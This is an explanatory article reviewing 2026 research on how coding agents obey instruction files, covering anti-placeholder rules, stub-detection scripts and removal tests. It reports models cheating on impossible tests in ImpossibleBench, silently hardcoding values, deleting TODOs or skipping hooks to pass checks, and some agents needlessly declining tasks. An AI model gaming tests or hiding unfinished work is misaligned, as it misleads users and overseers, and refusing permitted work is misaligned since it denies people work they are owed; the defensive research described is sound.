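Agents can follow a written rule very reliably. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested whether agents would follow an instruction file when all the existing code contradicted it. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol worked on a web service with six endpoints, the addresses to which other programs send requests. All six used one convention, such as a particular way of writing IDs, and the rule required a different one. The agents used the new convention in all 60 runs with the rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, compared with none of the 60 runs without it.

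In a separate set of runs, agents adopted the new convention 59 times out of 60 when given only a written rule, and 38 times out of 60 when given only an example of the desired code. This suggests that stating a ban in words works better than relying on an agent to infer it from good code elsewhere in the project.

Gloaguen and colleagues also saw agents follow instructions about tools. Agents used the Python package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of this difference must come from the projects, since those whose files mention uv also use it.

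Compliance was much lower in an experiment that required agents to apply a rule repeatedly. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. He chose this marker because a program can detect it and no agent would add it without being told to, and none did in the runs without an instruction file. The experiment covered 1,650 sessions and about 16,000 functions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

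McMillan mainly wanted to know whether the structure of the file matters:

| What varied | Levels | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0% and 61.8% |
| Number of instruction files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2% and 61.7% |
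| A contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent and present | 63.7% and 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. For length and contradiction, a further analysis favoured no effect by roughly ten or twenty to one. The contradicting rule explicitly told agents never to put this kind of comment inside a function. The evidence on position and number of files is weaker and can't exclude effects smaller than about 6 points.

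These results weaken the usual advice to keep instruction files short, at least as a way of getting one simple rule followed. They only cover files of up to 500 lines, so they don't contradict Anthropic's advice by much, and a shorter file still leaves more of the context window for the work. If Claude Code may cut off a file, it still makes sense to put the rule near the top so that the agent receives it.

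The task affected compliance far more than the instruction file did. Claude added the marker to 71.3% of functions when it built an analytics dashboard and to 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that mainly involved changing old code, so McMillan doesn't conclude that agents generally follow rules less often when they edit existing code.

Compliance also fell as a session went on. On average, each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. If the chance of a marker was 70% for one function, this rate would reduce it to about 57% ten functions later:

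```text
odds at 70%            = 0.70 / 0.30        = 2.33
odds ten functions on  = 2.33 × 0.944^10    = 1.31
chance                 = 1.31 / (1 + 1.31)  = 57%
```

The actual decline was uneven. It was steep for the dashboard, where compliance in one type of file fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among the sixteenth and later ones. In a task that added a login system, compliance didn't decline steadily. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the results, so it needs to be confirmed by another experiment. The pattern gives some support to developers who complain that agents forget their instructions during a long job.

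The newer Claude Opus 4.7 added the marker to 82.0% of functions in the comparable condition. But it ran on a later version of Claude Code with adaptive thinking switched on, so the result may not be due entirely to the model. In a quarter of its trials, with and without instructions, it asked a clarifying question and wrote no code.

The difference between 60 out of 60 runs and roughly two thirds of functions probably comes from how often the agent has to apply the rule. In the first experiment, the rule governed one prominent choice about the code. The marker rule applied to every function, including minor ones written late in the session. An anti-placeholder rule also applies to every function, since an agent can leave a stub in any of them. It is harder to obey than the marker rule because adding a comment takes a few tokens, while replacing a stub with working code may take most of an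 hour.

Agents were least likely to obey rules that told them to stop. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on open-source projects with policies on AI-written contributions. In ordinary runs, no agent obeyed the policies that required it to refuse the work or hand it to a person. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 complied with rules to disclose that an AI had helped in 37% of runs, and with rules to verify its work in 42%.

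Agents read the policy in only 12 of the 347 ordinary runs that had a rule to follow. Unlike instruction files, these policies don't load automatically. Quoting the rule to the agents raised disclosure to 77% for Sonnet and 76% for GPT-5.5, but refusal stayed at 0% for three of the four combinations and reached only 10% for GPT-5.5. This suggests that "list what you did not finish" may work better in an anti-placeholder rule than "stop if you cannot finish", although the experiment didn't involve unfinished code.

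### Random rules, prohibitions and copied templates

Many people who share rule templates claim that their rules improve an agent's work. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim by giving the same agent good rules, irrelevant rules and scrambled rules. The researchers collected 679 instruction files from GitHub, including 193 from the awesome-cursorrules collection, and used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 for every run.

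The team first ran the agent without rules three times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark. They kept 58 that the agent had solved once or twice, because a rule has little room to help or hurt on a task that the agent always solves or never solves. They then placed different CLAUDE.md files in the projects.

| Rules in CLAUDE.md | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
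| None | 50.0% |
| Best practices chosen by the researchers | 63.8% |
| Three community files drawn at random | 63.8% |
| Popular community rules | 60.3% |
| Rules for the wrong kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Rules for the right kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Popular rules with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Community files already in CLAUDE.md format | 56.9% |

The random files did exactly as well as the researchers' chosen rules. Rules for the wrong kind of programming, such as advice about the web framework React in a Python project, did slightly better than rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues propose that structured instructions make the model work more carefully whatever their content, an effect they call context priming.

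The evidence that rules help at all is weaker than this table suggests. None of the seven rule sets differed significantly from no rules when the team compared them individually. The team's main argument is that all seven did better than no rules, which would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. But the comparisons all used the same single run without rules, so if the agent happened to do badly in that run, every rule set would seem to help.

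That may well have happened. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent passed 60.3% without rules, averaged over three runs, and between 59% and 67% with one to 50 rules. On a smaller group of tasks, it passed 65.7% with the researchers' 18 chosen rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% in runs without rules. Little of the 13.8-point gain in the table remains in these comparisons. The finding that random and chosen rules did not clearly differ holds up better, though with 58 tasks the experiment could detect only differences of about 15 points or more.

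This means a good result is weak evidence that a template's wording helped. If a developer copies a file that bans placeholders and the agent then solves more tasks, a file about React might have had the same effect, or the improvement might be luck.

The content of rules can affect what an agent writes even when it has no visible effect on how many tasks the agent passes. The compliance experiments show that specific instructions change things tests usually don't detect, such as whether the agent uses uv or adds the right comments. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a set of rules cut the average length of GPT-4.1-mini's code from about 1,041 characters to 454, and rules about the form of the output contributed most.

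*Guardrails Beat Guidance* takes its title from another experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues removed their 18 rules one at a time and reran 35 tasks. Three rules appeared to help, because the agent passed at least two fewer tasks without them. All three were prohibitions, against refactoring unrelated code, installing new dependencies and changing unrelated files. Four rules appeared to hurt, and all of those told the agent to do something, such as follow the existing code style or handle edge cases.

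This is thin support for writing every rule as a ban. Only the rule against refactoring had a statistically significant effect, and it would not be significant after correcting for testing 18 rules at once. Two other prohibitions made no real difference. The rule against new dependencies had inconsistent results. When the agent received only that rule, it failed four of 17 tasks it normally solved, although it failed about two of them when rerun without any rules. All the runs used one agent and one model on Python bug fixes, and Zhang and colleagues want tests on other agents and benchmarks before anyone treats the pattern as universal.

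One of the 18 rules was against placeholders: "Ensure your changes are complete; do not leave TODOs or partial implementations." Zhang and colleagues classed 11 rules, including this one, as inert, meaning that removing the rule changed the result by no more than 5 points. Each of the 35 tasks is worth 2.9 points, so the agent passed at most one task more or fewer without the rule.

The result suggests that adding the rule to an already sensible file won't noticeably increase the number of bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 fixes. It doesn't show that the rule fails to prevent placeholders, because the researchers never counted them. The tasks were bug fixes in mature projects, where the agent may seldom leave a TODO comment anyway. The other 17 rules also stayed in the file, including one to fix the cause of a failing test instead of changing the test.

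### Instructions against cheating on tests

The most direct evidence on faked results comes from prompts, not instruction files. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification, so that models couldn't pass them honestly. For example, if the specification implied that a function should return 4 for some input, an altered test might require 5.

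The instructions told models to follow the specification. A model that did so would fail the altered test, so any passing solution had to violate the specification. The share of tasks a model passed is therefore its cheating rate, and an ideal model would score zero.

The experiment used 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the one-off version, the team changed the expected answer in a single test. In the conflicting version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, so no consistent program could pass both.

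Zhong and colleagues compared four wordings on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. All four forbade the model to modify the tests:

- Prompt A asked the model to implement the specification and pass all the tests.
- Prompt B left out the demand to pass the tests.
- Prompt C asked the model to look for flawed tests and explain them, and said that a correct implementation mattered more than passing them.
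- Prompt D told the model to stop if it found a flawed test and explain the problem. It added, "Do NOT try to carve out the code to pass the tests."

With prompts A and B, GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, both cheated on more than 85% of the problems. With prompt D, the rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The prompts made no significant difference to how well models did on the original, solvable problems.

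This is strong evidence that wording can reduce faking, at least for some models, but not that a short ban is enough. Prompts A and B contained a ban in capital letters, and the models still cheated on most of the problems. Prompt D had a broader description of the behaviour, an instruction to judge the tests critically, and something acceptable for the model to do when it couldn't succeed. Because several parts of the wording changed at once, the experiment can't show how much the sentence about carving out code contributed.

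The wording made less difference on the larger SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to ordinary development:

| Model on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks | Looser prompt, similar to B | Strict prompt, similar to D | Strict prompt with a way to hand over to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | Not reported | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | Much smaller reduction than for GPT-5 and o3 |

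In the last condition, a model that found an error in the task could submit a phrase asking for human help, which ended the attempt. For OpenAI's models, this option reduced cheating much more than stricter wording alone. A likely reason is that without it, models were sent back to try again after each failed submission. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%.

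Coding agents often work under similar pressure, since they run the tests, see a failure and try again. An anti-placeholder rule that lets the agent report an unfinished part gives it an alternative to trying again. The evidence that this option helps is mixed. It worked well for GPT-5 and o3 but not for Claude Opus 4.1, and agents in the study of contribution policies almost never stopped when the rules required it. ImpossibleBench explained the option in the task instructions, and a sentence in a long instruction file might have less effect.

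The rates also don't show how often agents fake results in normal projects, because honest work always fails in ImpossibleBench. In the currency converter, an honest solution can pass the test, so an agent has less reason to cheat. Even within the benchmark, GPT-5's cheating rate with a strict prompt ranged from 2.9% on the one-off LiveCodeBench problems to 76% on the one-off SWE-bench tasks.

The experiment also tested o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, and Qwen3-Coder. All its models date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer generations, which may cheat less often or respond differently to the same wording. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 already cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic ran its own impossible-task evaluation for Opus 4.1, but according to Zhong and colleagues, it didn't disclose how it built or scored the tasks.

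### An experiment on the rule itself

None of the experiments described here compares how many placeholders or faked results an agent leaves with and without an anti-placeholder rule in its instruction file. Zhang and colleagues put such a rule in a real CLAUDE.md but measured only whether the tests passed. Zhong and colleagues measured cheating but put their instructions in the prompt. An experiment that put the rule in an instruction file and measured cheating could answer the question fairly directly.

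It would need tasks in which agents sometimes fake results. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* shows what happens otherwise. Its author looked for certain kinds of bug with and without the rules file and found none in either condition, so the file had nothing to prevent. Three types of task would be useful:

- Tasks with a tempting shortcut, such as the currency converter, where both a real solution and a fixed value pass the visible test.
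- Tasks with a part that the agent can't finish, such as a payment function when nobody has named a payment company.
- Tasks that need a mock, a constant or a temporary TODO comment, to check whether the rule interferes with legitimate work.

The researchers would try out the tasks on each agent separately, since Khatri found that a task that is borderline for one agent is often too easy or too hard for another. Some tasks should require 15 or more functions, because compliance may decline during a session, as it did in McMillan's experiment, and a short task could then make the rule look more reliable than it is.

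Each agent would then attempt the same tasks with four versions of the instruction file:

| Version | Contents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Build commands, test commands and code style |
| Padded | The ordinary file, plus unrelated rules as long as the full anti-placeholder rule |
| Short ban | The ordinary file, plus "No placeholders, mocks or hardcoded values" |
| Full rule | The ordinary file, plus a rule that allows mocks in tests and requires the agent to report gaps |

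The padded file is included because of Zhang and colleagues' random rules. Agents might fake fewer results with the short ban than with the ordinary file simply because extra instructions make them more careful. A lower rate with the short ban than with the padded file would be better evidence that the ban itself works. Comparing the full rule with the short ban would show whether adding exceptions and a way to report gaps helps.

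The main result should be the share of runs with a silent substitution, meaning a stub, fake service or fixed value that the closing message doesn't mention. The researchers should count disclosed gaps separately. Otherwise an agent that writes "live rates are not connected" would score as badly as one that claims the converter is finished.

Hidden tests would catch many substitutions, such as a converter that gives the same answer when the exchange rate changes. People would still need to read the code and the closing message, without knowing which instruction file the agent had received. A model could help them sort the cases but shouldn't decide alone. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in the SWE-bench attempts, the models detected only 42% to 65% of it.

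The number of runs depends on how often agents fake results without the rule. A standard formula gives the number needed for each version of the file, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

```text
n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 - m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 - p) + q(1 - q)))² / (p - q)²

p = rate of silent substitutions without the rule
q = rate with the rule
m = average of p and q
```

If the rule cuts the rate from 20% to 10%, the experiment needs about 200 runs per version to detect the change. Detecting a cut from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300. The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not, so adding tasks would be better than repeating a few of them many times. Khatri estimated that detecting a 10-point change in correctness would take 120 to 200 tasks with three attempts each.

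The researchers would also have to look at the different faults together. Suppose the short ban reduced the share of runs with TODO comments from 30% to 10%, but silent fixed values rose from 10% to 25%. Someone who counted only TODO comments would call the rule a success, although users would receive more code that only looked finished. The full rule would be working if it reduced silent substitutions and increased the number of gaps that agents reported, even if agents completed no more tasks.

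## What can developers do when the written rule fails or goes out of date?

If an agent keeps leaving stubs despite a written rule, the team can use a separate program to look for them. But the program can only find faults that someone can describe as a pattern in the code.

### A search for unfinished code

The developer first has to turn "no stubs" into things a program can recognise. In a Python project, these might be the word TODO, the phrase "not implemented", and functions with nothing in them. This script looks for all three in files that differ from the main branch, and skips `tests/`:

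```python
import ast, re, subprocess, sys

changed = subprocess.run(
    ["git", "diff", "--name-only", "--diff-filter=d", "main",
     "--", "*.py", ":!tests/"],
    capture_output=True, text=True, check=True).stdout.splitlines()

def is_empty(function):          # only "pass", "..." or a description
    return all(isinstance(s, ast.Pass) or
               (isinstance(s, ast.Expr) and isinstance(s.value, ast.Constant))
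               for s in function.body)

found = False
for path in changed:
    text = open(path).read()
    for number, line in enumerate(text.splitlines(), 1):
        if re.search(r"todo|not.?implemented", line, re.IGNORECASE):
            print(f"{path}:{number}: {line.strip()}")
            found = True
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(text)):
        if isinstance(node, (ast.FunctionDef, ast.AsyncFunctionDef)) and is_empty(node):
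            print(f"{path}:{node.lineno}: {node.name} is empty")
            found = True

sys.exit(1 if found else 0)
```

The script gets the list of changed files from Git, searches each file line by line for the two phrases, and then parses it to find empty functions. If it finds anything, it prints the location and exits with an error code.

A hook or a merge check acts on that code. Git cancels a commit if the pre-commit hook, a script that runs just before each commit, ends with an error. In Claude Code, a PreToolUse hook can run the search before the agent commits. A team can also run the search on every pull request and refuse to merge until it passes. The merge check is harder to avoid, because Git's `--no-verify` option lets an agent or a person skip the pre-commit hook. The hook gives the agent quicker feedback, so using both makes sense.

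Suppose an agent changes `payments/rates.py` so that it contains this code:

```python
class RateSource:
    def fetch(self, pair):
        raise NotImplementedError    # each provider adds its own version

class SilentLogger:
    def log(self, message):
        pass

def refresh_rates():
    pass

def usd_to_gbp(amount):
    # TODO: fetch the live rate
    return amount * 0.78

def usd_to_eur(amount):
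    return amount * 0.90
```

| Function | Search result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| `refresh_rates` | Flagged as empty | Yes, it is a stub |
| `usd_to_gbp` | Flagged for its TODO comment | Yes, the rate is fixed |
| `fetch` | Flagged for `NotImplementedError` | No, other classes are meant to fill it in |
| `log` | Flagged as empty | No, a silent logger should do nothing |
| `usd_to_eur` | Not flagged | No, the rate is fixed |

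The search misses `usd_to_eur` because nothing in the code marks it as unfinished. A function that calculates a 90% refund could contain the same line and be correct. A search for every number would find the fixed rate, but also every legitimate constant.

The agent can pass the check by deleting the comment from `usd_to_gbp`, just as it could with a written ban on TODO comments. The team can reduce this risk by allowing any TODO that carries an issue number and printing those TODOs in the pull request, so that the agent can pass without hiding unfinished work.

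Searches for text patterns make similar mistakes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, describes a hook meant to block dangerous commands in his own repository. The hook stopped a harmless edit because the commit message quoted a forbidden command, and it missed `git reset --hard` when other options came between `git` and `reset`.

### Faults that need a test or a reader

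| Fault | What can find it |
|---|---|
| TODO comment or empty function | A text search |
| Fixed exchange rate | A test that changes the stand-in's rate between runs |
| Special case for a known test input | A test with inputs the agent hasn't seen |
| Fake payment service in the product | A test against the provider's test system, or human review |
| Loosened or deleted test | Human review of every changed test |
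| Gap missing from the closing message | A person who compares the message with the code |

The agent shouldn't be the only author of the tests, since it can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. Testing on unseen inputs only helps if the agent can't access them.

*Agent development model* describes how agents write most of the code for zmNinjaNg, an app for viewing security cameras. One of its rules against hardcoding forbids fixed refresh intervals and names the functions that supply the correct ones. An automatic test confirms that those functions still exist, so the rule can't refer to deleted code. But no check catches a new 30-second timer that breaks the rule, so the project leaves that to review.

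The project requires a script for every rule that a script could check. The requirement followed an audit in which every rule with a script had held and all the others had been broken. The scripted rules held almost by definition, because a change that fails the script can't merge. The failure of every unscripted rule is more informative, though the project doesn't say how many rules the audit covered.

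Checks can fail silently too. In one zmNinjaNg session, a tool that shortens command output hid a failing test and lost the error code of a failed check. The project now runs its checks without that tool.

### Checks generated from the instruction file

Writing a script for each rule takes time. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, automates the work with a tool that turns an instruction file into checks. The tool first splits the file by its headings, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. A model rewrites each instruction as a complete sentence and sorts it into one of four types:

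- For rules about commands, a small wrapper intercepts the command and blocks it before it runs.
- For rules about code, a program parses the files and looks for the forbidden pattern.
- For rules about structure, a program maps which parts of the project import which others.
- For rules about intent, another model judges the change and issues a warning but doesn't block it.

Claude Code writes the programs for the first three types, and developers can read and edit these programs before using them. A ban on TODO comments would fit the second type. The rule "Never return a fixed value in place of live data" probably belongs to the fourth type, which gives the weakest protection.

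Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug fixes from 12 Python projects, using GPT-5.2 as the coding model. The agent had an AGENTS.md file in its context in all three conditions, and in two of them it also received up to five rounds of feedback.

| Feedback | Patches with no violation | Bugs fixed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% | 185 seconds |
| From a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 379 seconds |
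| From ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 240 seconds |

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites 67.0% and 88.3% as compliance rates, and both match Sharma's results. More precisely, they are the percentages of finished patches in which the checks found no violation.

The comparison favours ContextCov because the same checks gave the agent feedback and scored its final work. Human reviewers examined 384 violations that the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code and judged 82.8% of the flags correct. At that rate, about one flag in six would lead an agent to change code that was fine. The sample can't be used to estimate how many real violations the checks missed. The projects had no instruction files, so a model wrote them from the projects' documentation and settings.

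The result for feedback from a second model needs more caution. Sharma reports the same figures, 151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations, whether the checks or the second model score the patches. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree so closely, so one set of figures may be an error.

The tool interprets ambiguous rules strictly. "Use pnpm", for example, blocks three other package managers everywhere in the project. Sharma argues that developers can correct a false alarm by making the rule more precise, while a missed violation stays in the code. Strictness is reasonable for package managers, but a strict reading of "no mocks" would block much of a normal test suite. A team should narrow that rule before generating a check from it.

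### Why instruction files keep growing

Teams that respond to every failure with another rule end up with long files. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file grew by an average of 226% over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39.

Developers usually remove many instructions at once. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% went in a commit that cut at least three quarters of the file. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through such a rewrite, the number of instructions kept growing, by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and 4.8% after it.

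Older instructions were also less likely to be deleted than newer ones. One would expect the opposite if developers removed rules as they went out of date. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added a rule and then can't tell whether it is safe to delete. This fits the finding that developers deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. But the evidence is correlational, and old rules might also survive because they are more useful.

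Chakrabarti recommends writing the reason next to the rule. Only 0.9% of the instructions included a reason. To test the idea, he had models maintain a prompt for writing tasks. The models couldn't see the tasks' requirements and learned about them only from reports of failures. After 51 rounds, prompts maintained without comments were 211.3% larger than the reference prompt, or about three times its size. Prompts maintained with comments recording the reason for each instruction were 1.4% larger. Both kinds met 44% of the hidden requirements.

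There is much less evidence from real instruction files. Models pruned 11 of them, and Chakrabarti scored the results on 680 task-instruction pairs. Agents met 44.2% of the requirements with files pruned using comments, and 37.5% with versions cut down by the projects' own maintainers. This relative difference is the 17.7% improvement in the paper's summary. Agents met 42.1% with the original files, so pruning them using comments added only about two percentage points.

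Comments are still cheap to add, because Claude Code strips HTML comments before loading the file. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi advises recording which model prompted each rule and when to test it again:

```markdown
<!-- Added March 2026. Opus 4.6 returned a fixed exchange rate
     in payments/rates.py. Test again when we change models. -->
- Compute or fetch any result that depends on live data.
```

Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, looked for six faults, including growth, in 100 popular projects. They drew the list from 14 articles and guides, then used a model to detect four of the faults and simple counts to detect the other two. One researcher checked the model's findings by hand.

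| Fault | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats rules that an automatic tool already checks | 62 | 58 |
| Has 200 lines or more | 42 | Not needed |
| Includes specialised instructions that few tasks need | 35 | 29 |
| Contains contradictory instructions | 28 | 16 |
| Never changed after its creation | 24 | Not needed |
| Points to another document without explaining it | 16 | 14 |

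Of the 100 files, 91 had at least one flag. Dos Santos and colleagues didn't run any agents, so they didn't measure whether the flagged files made agents perform worse. The list reflects what the articles advise, and some of that advice is uncertain. McMillan, for instance, found no effect of file length on adherence to a simple rule.

The first fault applies to a team that adds the TODO search to its merge checks, because a line in the instruction file that forbids TODO comments then largely duplicates the check. The team can instead use the file for what the search can't find, such as hardcoded values and gaps left out of the closing message.

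Some teams also limit length. zmNinjaNg has a test that fails if its main instruction files exceed 2,000 words in total. An earlier, lower limit twice forced developers to trim the text. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi capped his AGENTS.md, but the rules moved into other files that load on demand, and his total rule text rose from 4,921 to 17,366 words in 18 days. He cut it by 32%, but it grew by 27% within three weeks.

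### Rules that outlive the failure

Those figures come from six weeks of records that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi kept on his own setup, a private repository of notes and scripts for things like job applications and language study. Three agent tools worked on it under shared rules. He recorded 118 failures, of which 48 were out-of-date documentation and 20 were wrong facts. None of his named categories is unfinished code. New or edited written rules fixed 23 failures, and scripts, hooks and other executable fixes dealt with 38. For the other 57, he or an agent only corrected the document.

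The same kind of failure recurred after 39 of the fixes and did not recur after eight. The outcome of the other 71 was unclear. The method made success harder to record than failure, because a fix had to last at least seven days to count as a success, while a single recurrence at any time counted against it.

He then replayed five of the failures in copies of the repository, with and without the fix, running Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times in each condition. In one of the failures, an agent had added a new skill and left the number of skills wrong elsewhere in the documentation. Without an automatic check, the agent repeated this mistake in all three runs. When the check was added, it rejected the commit and listed the wrong lines, and the agent corrected them in both runs it completed.

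Three other failures didn't occur in any run, with or without the fix. Only one of these cases tested whether a written rule was still necessary. The rule told agents to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in all three runs without it. In the other two cases, either another ban on the same behaviour stayed in place or the agent never reached the point where the fix would have applied. It is plausible that rules remain after agents stop making the mistakes they were written to prevent, but the evidence here comes from one rule and very few runs, so a team would have to test this on its own rules.

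In the fifth replay, the agents' instructions to pause minor work when a deadline was close misfired. The copies contained old deadlines that looked imminent, and Sonnet 5.5 declined the task in all six runs.

### Anthropic's advice for newer models

Anthropic now tells developers to delete more of their instructions. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic replaced a rule against writing comments by default with an instruction to match the surrounding code. The old rule would have conflicted with any instruction file that required a TODO comment at each gap in the code.

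Anthropic doesn't describe those evaluations, and an ordinary coding test could miss a silent stub. The company was also pruning its own prompt, which it could test at a scale few teams can match. For CLAUDE.md, Anthropic suggests asking of each line, "Would removing this cause Claude to make mistakes?" An Anthropic course recommends keeping instructions about things Claude repeatedly gets wrong. By that standard, a rule against placeholders should stay as long as the agent still leaves them.

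Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models, so wording written to make a model use a tool more often can now make it overuse the tool. The guide suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". It also recommends giving the reason for a rule, because Claude can generalise from the explanation. The warning is about tools and skills, but it is reasonable to infer that it also applies to rules such as "NEVER leave placeholders". Anthropic advises developers to retest any advice about a named model before applying it to another.

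Instructions to double-check work may also need trimming. The website claudefa.st quotes Anthropic as saying that explicit verification instructions make Opus 5 verify too much, and that removing them saves tokens without lowering quality. But developers don't need to rewrite every prompt at once, since Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* also describes the model as performing well with existing Opus 4.8 prompts.

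### Whether to retire the rule

One argument for keeping an anti-placeholder rule is that it uses few tokens. The longer rule for the online shop is roughly 200 tokens, or about 0.1% of a 200,000-token context window. One fake payment function that reaches customers could cost far more than years of those tokens. Placeholder code is also hard to notice, so a team that deletes the rule and sees no problems may have missed them.

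But the same argument would justify keeping every rule, and many small rules make a long file. Rules can also do harm. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Codex CLI scored lower with the rules file but passed every hidden test with a neutral file of the same length, so the content of the rules probably caused the drop, rather than the extra text. An agent that overreacts to "no mocks" could remove useful mocks from the tests or refuse to build a prototype.

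Agents are at risk of overreacting to a rule mostly when its wording is broad or emphatic, and a team can fix the wording without deleting the rule. A short, specific rule about fixed values and undisclosed gaps seems worth keeping until a test shows that the agent no longer needs it. Duplicate bans and lines in capitals are better candidates for removal.

### A removal test

A team can find out whether its own agent still needs the rule with a much smaller experiment than a general study would require:

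1. Choose about ten tasks from the project's history, including some in which an agent once left a stub or faked a result. Add one that properly needs a mock.
2. Make two separate copies of the repository as it was before each task, and delete the rule from one. Use the same commit message in both, so that the history doesn't reveal the change.
3. Check that no personal file loads the same rule. In Claude Code, also set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_AUTO_MEMORY=1`, because the agent's own notes could contain it.
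4. Run every task at least three times in each copy, with the same model and settings and a new session each time.
5. Run the stub search and the hidden tests on the results. Then have someone who doesn't know which copy is which count undisclosed gaps, disclosed gaps and needless refusals.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 runs took 10 minutes and cost about $3.55, though most coding tasks would take longer. Three runs without a fault prove little. If an agent fakes results at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 - r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

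```text
r = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

 3 clean runs:  r = 63%
30 clean runs:  r = 10%
60 clean runs:  r =  5%
```

If the file contains both "no stubs" and "finish every part of the task", removing only one may change nothing, because the other still covers the same fault. Chakrabarti points out that a complete audit would have to test every combination of instructions, about 550 billion for a file with 39. It is more practical to remove all the rules about unfinished work together, then restore them one at a time if faults appear.

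| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| No undisclosed gaps in either copy | Delete the rule, keep the merge check, and repeat the test after a model change |
| Fewer undisclosed gaps with the rule | Keep it |
| As many undisclosed gaps with the rule as without | Rewrite the rule, or replace it with a hook or a test |
| Missing mocks or needless refusals only with the rule | Narrow the wording and run the test again |
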